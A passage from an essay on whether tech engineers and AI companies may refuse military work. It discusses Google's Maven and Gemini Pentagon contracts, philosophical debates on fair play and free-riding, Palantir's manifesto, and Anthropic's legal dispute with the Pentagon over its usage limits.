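Refusing to start a project is very different from abandoning soldiers who already rely on it. Google served out its Maven contract, and the government remained free to hire someone else, so the protesters did not override anyone's vote. Elections are also a weak check on a program that voters have never heard of. But secrecy also limits what engineers know, and they may not see intelligence that would justify the work, so their dissent is better evidence that a program needs scrutiny than that it is wrong.

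### Declining the work and deciding for the company

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished civil disobedience, a public appeal to the majority to change a law or policy, from conscientious refusal, in which a person declines to comply with an order and need not try to persuade anyone else. Rawls was writing about citizens and the law, but the distinction also applies to employees. Laura Nolan left Google, whereas the employees who signed the protest letter asked for a permanent rule that would also bind tens of thousands of colleagues who had not signed it, some of whom may have been glad to help the Pentagon.

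A company-wide rule against defense work needs a stronger justification than a personal exemption does. Employees may argue for such a rule, as they may argue about anything else their company does, but their consciences alone do not entitle them to it. Microsoft's offer of a transfer would satisfy an engineer who only wants to avoid defense work herself.

That solution works when military work is a separate project, but not for a general-purpose model such as Gemini, because everyone who improves the model improves the version the Pentagon uses. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid, still concluded that she had to leave. An employee who objects at such a company can resign or try to change what it sells. The case for collective demands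 was therefore stronger in 2026 than in 2018, although the demands' chances of success were falling.

### Google drops the pledge and signs

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Google's post explaining the change, *Responsible AI*, cites a global competition for AI leadership and states that "democracies should lead in AI development." Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post and later said that the principles had not changed and had always required benefits to "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm. The 2018 text did apply that test to harmful technologies in general, but it ruled out weapons separately, whatever the benefits. Turner replies that a principle has to bind people beforehand, or they will argue their way around it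 once the benefits look large enough.

In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified workloads, meaning any use of Google's AI on secret government networks. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that the signers came from DeepMind and the cloud division and included more than 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defense contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’* quotes a passage in which they based their duty to object on their "proximity to this technology," which echoes the 2018 line about outsourcing.

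A ban on all classified work would also have excluded harmless or plainly defensive uses. Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had written a 25-page alternative that allowed missile defense, logistics and much intelligence analysis, and required human control over each use of force. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment.

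Google signed within days. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose." It states that Gemini is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance unless people properly supervise and control it. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions and requires the company to help adjust the model's safety filters on request. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said that OpenAI's deal seemed to contain a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's had none. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

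### Why the employees lost

The letter gathered around a thousand signatures, about a quarter of the 2018 total, partly because many employees never heard about it. News of Maven had spread through an internal mailing list, and Laura Nolan told Fortune that Google later shut down many of its lists and its internal social network. She also blamed layoffs and executives' hope that AI will replace engineers. Google had also shown that it would punish disruption. *I’ve Worked at Google for Decades. I’m Sickened by What It’s Doing* (Jackson, 2025) says that the company fired 50 people after sit-ins in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, and that many of them had not taken part directly.

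Google also had more to lose by refusing. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused them and the Pentagon was trying to cut it off from defense business. Turner guessed that even 100 research engineers quitting would not change Google's decision, because AI companies depend far more on a few star researchers. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief backing Anthropic and stayed at Google after the deal. Turner inferred from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Turner could not know what Dean said in private.

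Internal objections still sometimes work. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Lazare recounts in *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, after months of staff protests and a press investigation into the unit's storage of Palestinians' phone calls. In both cases somebody could identify a specific use of the technology, but Google's reviewers and employees may never learn of specific uses on a classified network.

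Since the deal, resignation has been the most visible form of protest. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, left saying that Google's management had "lost its moral compass." Turner also left, and Liguori and another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, followed in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews with them, quotes Kirsch as saying that Google seems to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns.

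Other workers are trying to organize. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to trigger a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership. Google says it has acted in good faith. Even if the unions win, the statutory procedure would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would still have to persuade it to discuss its military contracts.

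## Whether refusing defense work is free-riding

In their first chapter, Karp and Zamiska write that engineers who avoid military work live under an American "security umbrella" and yet "are responsible for none of its costs." A page earlier, they write that the technology industry has an obligation "to support the state that made its rise possible." They combine these two complaints, but either could be true without the other. An engineer who moved to California last year owes nothing for the research grants of the 1960s, yet the armed forces protect her today. A founder who got rich on those grants and then emigrated may still have an obligation to the state, although he no longer lives under its protection.

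The debt argument is about the past:

1. Public money, law and military protection made Silicon Valley's rise possible.
2. People who prosper through someone else's help owe support in return.
3. The state now needs engineers to build military software.
4. So Silicon Valley's engineers ought to build it.

The free-riding charge is about the present:

1. American engineers enjoy security that the armed forces provide.
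2. Other people bear costs to provide it.
3. Anyone who benefits from a shared effort must bear a fair share of its costs.
4. An engineer who refuses military work bears less than her fair share.
5. So she is free-riding.

Engineers pay taxes, and well-paid engineers pay a lot of them, so "none of its costs" is false. The free-riding charge has to be that they contribute too little.

### When a benefit creates a duty

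Philosophers call the third premise of the free-riding charge the principle of fairness, or fair play. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave the modern version in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect the same from everyone who has benefited. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights* explains that such rights differ from rights under a contract because the people who bear the duties did not volunteer for them.

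John Rawls took up the idea in 1964 and added the conditions that the scheme must be just and the person must have accepted its benefits. Someone who accepts them and then doesn't do his part takes advantage of the others, even if the scheme can work without him, just as a passenger who doesn't buy a ticket is free-riding even though the train still runs. So the fact that Palantir took over Maven doesn't answer the free-riding charge.

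Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example. Some of your neighbors set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it by playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no obligation to give up your day, because people cannot put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for.

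In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons accepts that fairness can bind people, but only those who accept a benefit rather than merely receive it. To accept it, they must either try to get it or take it willingly, knowing that it comes from other people's cooperation. Someone living in Ohio cannot opt out of the protection that American missiles provide, and may never have thought about it. Simmons concludes that most citizens only receive such benefits, so fairness gives them no general duty to the state. By 1971 Rawls also doubted that the principle of fairness bound ordinary citizens, and relied instead on a natural duty to support just institutions.

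The political theorist George Klosko replied that defense differs from a neighborhood radio show because everyone needs physical security, whatever else they want from life, so we can presume that people want it without asking them. On his view, receiving such a good is enough to create a duty, provided that the good is worth its cost and the burdens are fair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* objects that if the importance of the good is what matters, the obligation may really rest on a natural duty to help supply essential goods to one's compatriots, rather than on fairness. In *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (2004), Klosko later based political obligation on fairness together with a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good.

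Klosko's reply succeeds in the case of defense. Few people would sympathize with a rich man who refused to pay for the army because he had never asked for one. Karp and Zamiska's third premise therefore stands, and the remaining dispute is over what a fair share is.

### An engineer who pays her taxes

Suppose an engineer pays her taxes and obeys the law, but declines a job on a targeting project and works on search instead. Her taxes help pay for the project she declined, along with soldiers, ships and the salaries of the people who took the job.

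In Hart's account, the rules of the scheme determine what each person has to do. In Nozick's story, the residents had a list with everyone's name on it. Americans' duties are set by the tax code, jury service and, in some wars, the draft. Congress decides what those duties are, and it has never required anyone to write targeting software. *Political Obligation as Fair Play*, a book chapter that defends the principle against Nozick, treats respect for the rule of law as an integral part of it. By that standard, the engineer has done her part even though she refuses defense work.

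Karp and Zamiska could say that the list is too short. That may be right, but it is a reason to change the law, and someone who complies with the current law is not a free-rider. Otherwise, every competent programmer at a bank or a hospital would be a free-rider too, including the many whom no defense company ever tried to hire, since refusing a defense job out of conscience is no less fair than never thinking about one.

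Philosophers also disagree over whether people who benefit may choose how to repay. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, argues against scholars who accept that fairness requires people to give something back but think recipients should decide what. If those scholars are right, the engineer could repay the country by teaching night classes. But an army needs money, and somebody has to make sure that enough people contribute it. If somebody has to specify the contribution, it should be the legislature, so neither side of this debate gives the choice to a software executive.

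Karp and Zamiska's best reply is that paying taxes does not supply scarce skills. If only a few hundred people can build a system that the country badly needs, their money is a poor substitute for their work. A duty to contribute can then become a duty to do one particular job. Similarly, if a passenger collapses on a plane and there is only one doctor aboard, she has a duty to help even though she paid for her ticket.

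The doctor's duty, however, comes from the passenger's need and not from any benefit she has received, so she would have the same duty if she were a foreigner who had never paid or received a cent. It also depends on the treatment being necessary and on nobody else being able to give it. For a targeting system, both conditions are disputed. The argument fails for most engineers because the Pentagon can usually buy their skills with tax money, as it did when Palantir took over from Google. It is stronger for the few researchers whom the Pentagon couldn't replace at any salary, if the threat is serious and the project is a defensible answer to it.

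They might also reply that the risks of war fall on a few. A soldier can lose his life, and other people's income tax does not make up for that. This is the most serious unfairness in the present system, but writing software would not correct it. An engineer who takes the targeting job works in an office for a good salary and runs no more risk than the one who turned it down, so if safety at home makes people free-riders, Palantir's engineers are free-riders too.

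### What past help can require

The debt argument goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates explains why he will not escape from prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* finds both arguments there, one from gratitude, because Socrates owes Athens his birth, upbringing and education, and a separate one from fair play. But Socrates was defending obedience to a court's verdict, and most later theories of political obligation are also meant to show why people should obey the law. An engineer who turns down a lawful job offer has not disobeyed anyone, so such a theory could be correct and still not apply to her.

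Karp and Zamiska have good evidence that the government helped the technology industry. The Air Force supported the research for J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis," an early vision of people and computers thinking together. The defense research agency that hired him in 1962 went on to develop precursors of the internet and the global positioning system. It's less clear who owes what as a result. The government received the missiles and satellites it bought from companies in Santa Clara County, and Karp and Zamiska themselves write that the state was "equally reliant" on the advances its money produced. If both sides got what they bargained for, it isn't obvious that later generations on either side owe the other anything.

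The benefits also spread far beyond Silicon Valley. Truck drivers and farmers use satellite navigation, and few people think they owe the Pentagon their labor. The founders and shareholders of technology companies gained much more than farmers did, which supports taxing them more heavily, but it is little reason to think a newly hired programmer owes defense work.

Even a real debt of gratitude rarely requires a specific service. A woman whose uncle paid for medical school owes him a good deal, but that doesn't entitle him to choose which patients she treats. Klosko, whose own theory rests on fairness, argues in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* (1998) that theories based on gratitude struggle to determine exactly what people owe. Past help can require a specific service when the recipient agreed to it beforehand. The American military pays for students' degrees on condition that they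 serve for several years, and a graduate who then refuses has broken a promise. The government could have attached similar terms to its research grants, but it mostly did not, and it cannot add them sixty years later.

### Sharing the risk

Karp and Zamiska would address the unequal risk through national service. Palantir's 22 points, as quoted in Spiers (2026), *Palantir's Manifesto Promises a Dystopian Future*, state that such service "should be a universal duty," that the country should consider giving up its all-volunteer force, and that it should fight "the next war" only if everyone "shares in the risk and the cost." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the idea pays homage to the late New York congressman Charles Rangel, who wanted to bring back the draft. Karp and Zamiska write in the book that since conscription ended in 1973, a generation of political elites "has essentially enlisted others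 to fight their wars abroad."

Spiers objects that Karp is 58, has never served and has no children, so he would be volunteering other people, but his circumstances don't make the proposal wrong. It addresses free-riding much better than asking engineers to take defense jobs, because it would be a legal requirement for everyone and would include the danger as well as the work. It might also make politicians slower to start wars that their own children would have to fight.

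The two sentences in Palantir's list do not mention conscientious objectors, so it is uncertain whether the proposal would leave room for them. Existing American draft law exempts people who oppose all war on religious or deeply held moral grounds, and they can do civilian work instead. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption does not cover someone who objects only to a particular war. Most of the engineers in this dispute would not qualify, since they accept military force in some circumstances and object to certain wars or weapons. Rawls would have given them more room to refuse, since he thought that conscription was justified only to defend liberty itself and that a person may refuse to fight in a war with unjust aims.

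A universal service scheme could offer everyone a civilian option, such as work in hospitals or disaster relief. That would be fair to engineers who won't build targeting software, but it would also mean accepting that people can do their share without building weapons.

The condition on "the next war" also fits badly with the book's chapter on the rifle, in which the engineer's duty to equip the Marine doesn't depend on the debate over sending him. The next war, against Iran, began in February 2026 with an all-volunteer force and without congressional approval, according to Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026). Karp and Zamiska's test would have counted against fighting it, and so would have given an engineer who took the test seriously a reason to refuse to work on it.

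### A supplier with two conditions

The charge of free-riding fits companies even less well than it fits individuals. Liberties points out that every Big Tech firm works with the American government, and that together they hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts. By 2026 the sharpest dispute was over a supplier that was willing to serve the military, but within limits.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That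 fall, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military systems because an adversary might sabotage them. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The court later found these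 threats hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei replied that he could not agree "in good conscience." On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He wrote that the fate of the armed forces was not for "unelected tech executives" to decide. Karp had said almost exactly the same thing about Google's engineers in 2019.

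Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth relied on two statutes. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Government lawyers no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating with Amodei and told him "we are very close here." But the court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

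The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, citing the difficulty of managing military procurement during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that a government lawyer told a hearing in May there was a "very real prospect of new red lines." On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. The courts conflict partly because they were applying different statutes, but they also disagree about the Constitution.

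Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case.

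### Service without conditions

At a conference held by the venture capital firm a16z in early March, Karp warned that if Silicon Valley takes away everyone's white-collar jobs and also sets out to "screw the military," the government will nationalize its technology (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). He expected the left and the right to agree on nationalization. Palantir had a direct interest in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon because its platform relies on models like Claude, and Karp said he had been "heavily involved" in questions about what could be deployed and where.

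His warning is a plausible prediction about politics, given that Hegseth had just threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation. But it doesn't show that Anthropic owed the Pentagon unlimited use, because a government may be able to compel a company to provide something it had no duty to provide.

The charge of free-riding fits Anthropic particularly badly. Gioino writes that the Pentagon confirmed Claude's importance in preparing the strike on Iran, so the company was contributing more to the military than almost any of its critics in the technology industry. The better complaint is that an officer in the middle of an operation cannot have a supplier deciding what the software may do. One of Hegseth's under secretaries said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission, in real time, before making an exception to the company's limits. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to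 reject that arrangement, but it could have done so by buying from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court.

Karp's objection to unelected engineers is also stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the limit on autonomous weapons. Whether a model is reliable enough to kill without supervision is partly an engineering question, and the people who built it know things about it that voters and generals do not. But Amodei has no more authority than any other citizen on the political question of whether the law adequately protects Americans from surveillance. He may still decline to sell a product for that use, because a seller who sets terms is not making public policy as long as the buyer can go elsewhere.

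A debt to the state would not rule out such terms, especially given the book's account of where the debt comes from. Karp and Zamiska write in their preface that Silicon Valley's rise would have been impossible without "the protection of individual rights against state encroachment." An engineer who takes that seriously could reasonably refuse to help the government watch its own citizens. Karp and Zamiska also write that people who build powerful technology "have a responsibility to expose and defend their views." Amodei had done that in an essay and a newspaper interview, and the Pentagon's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons.
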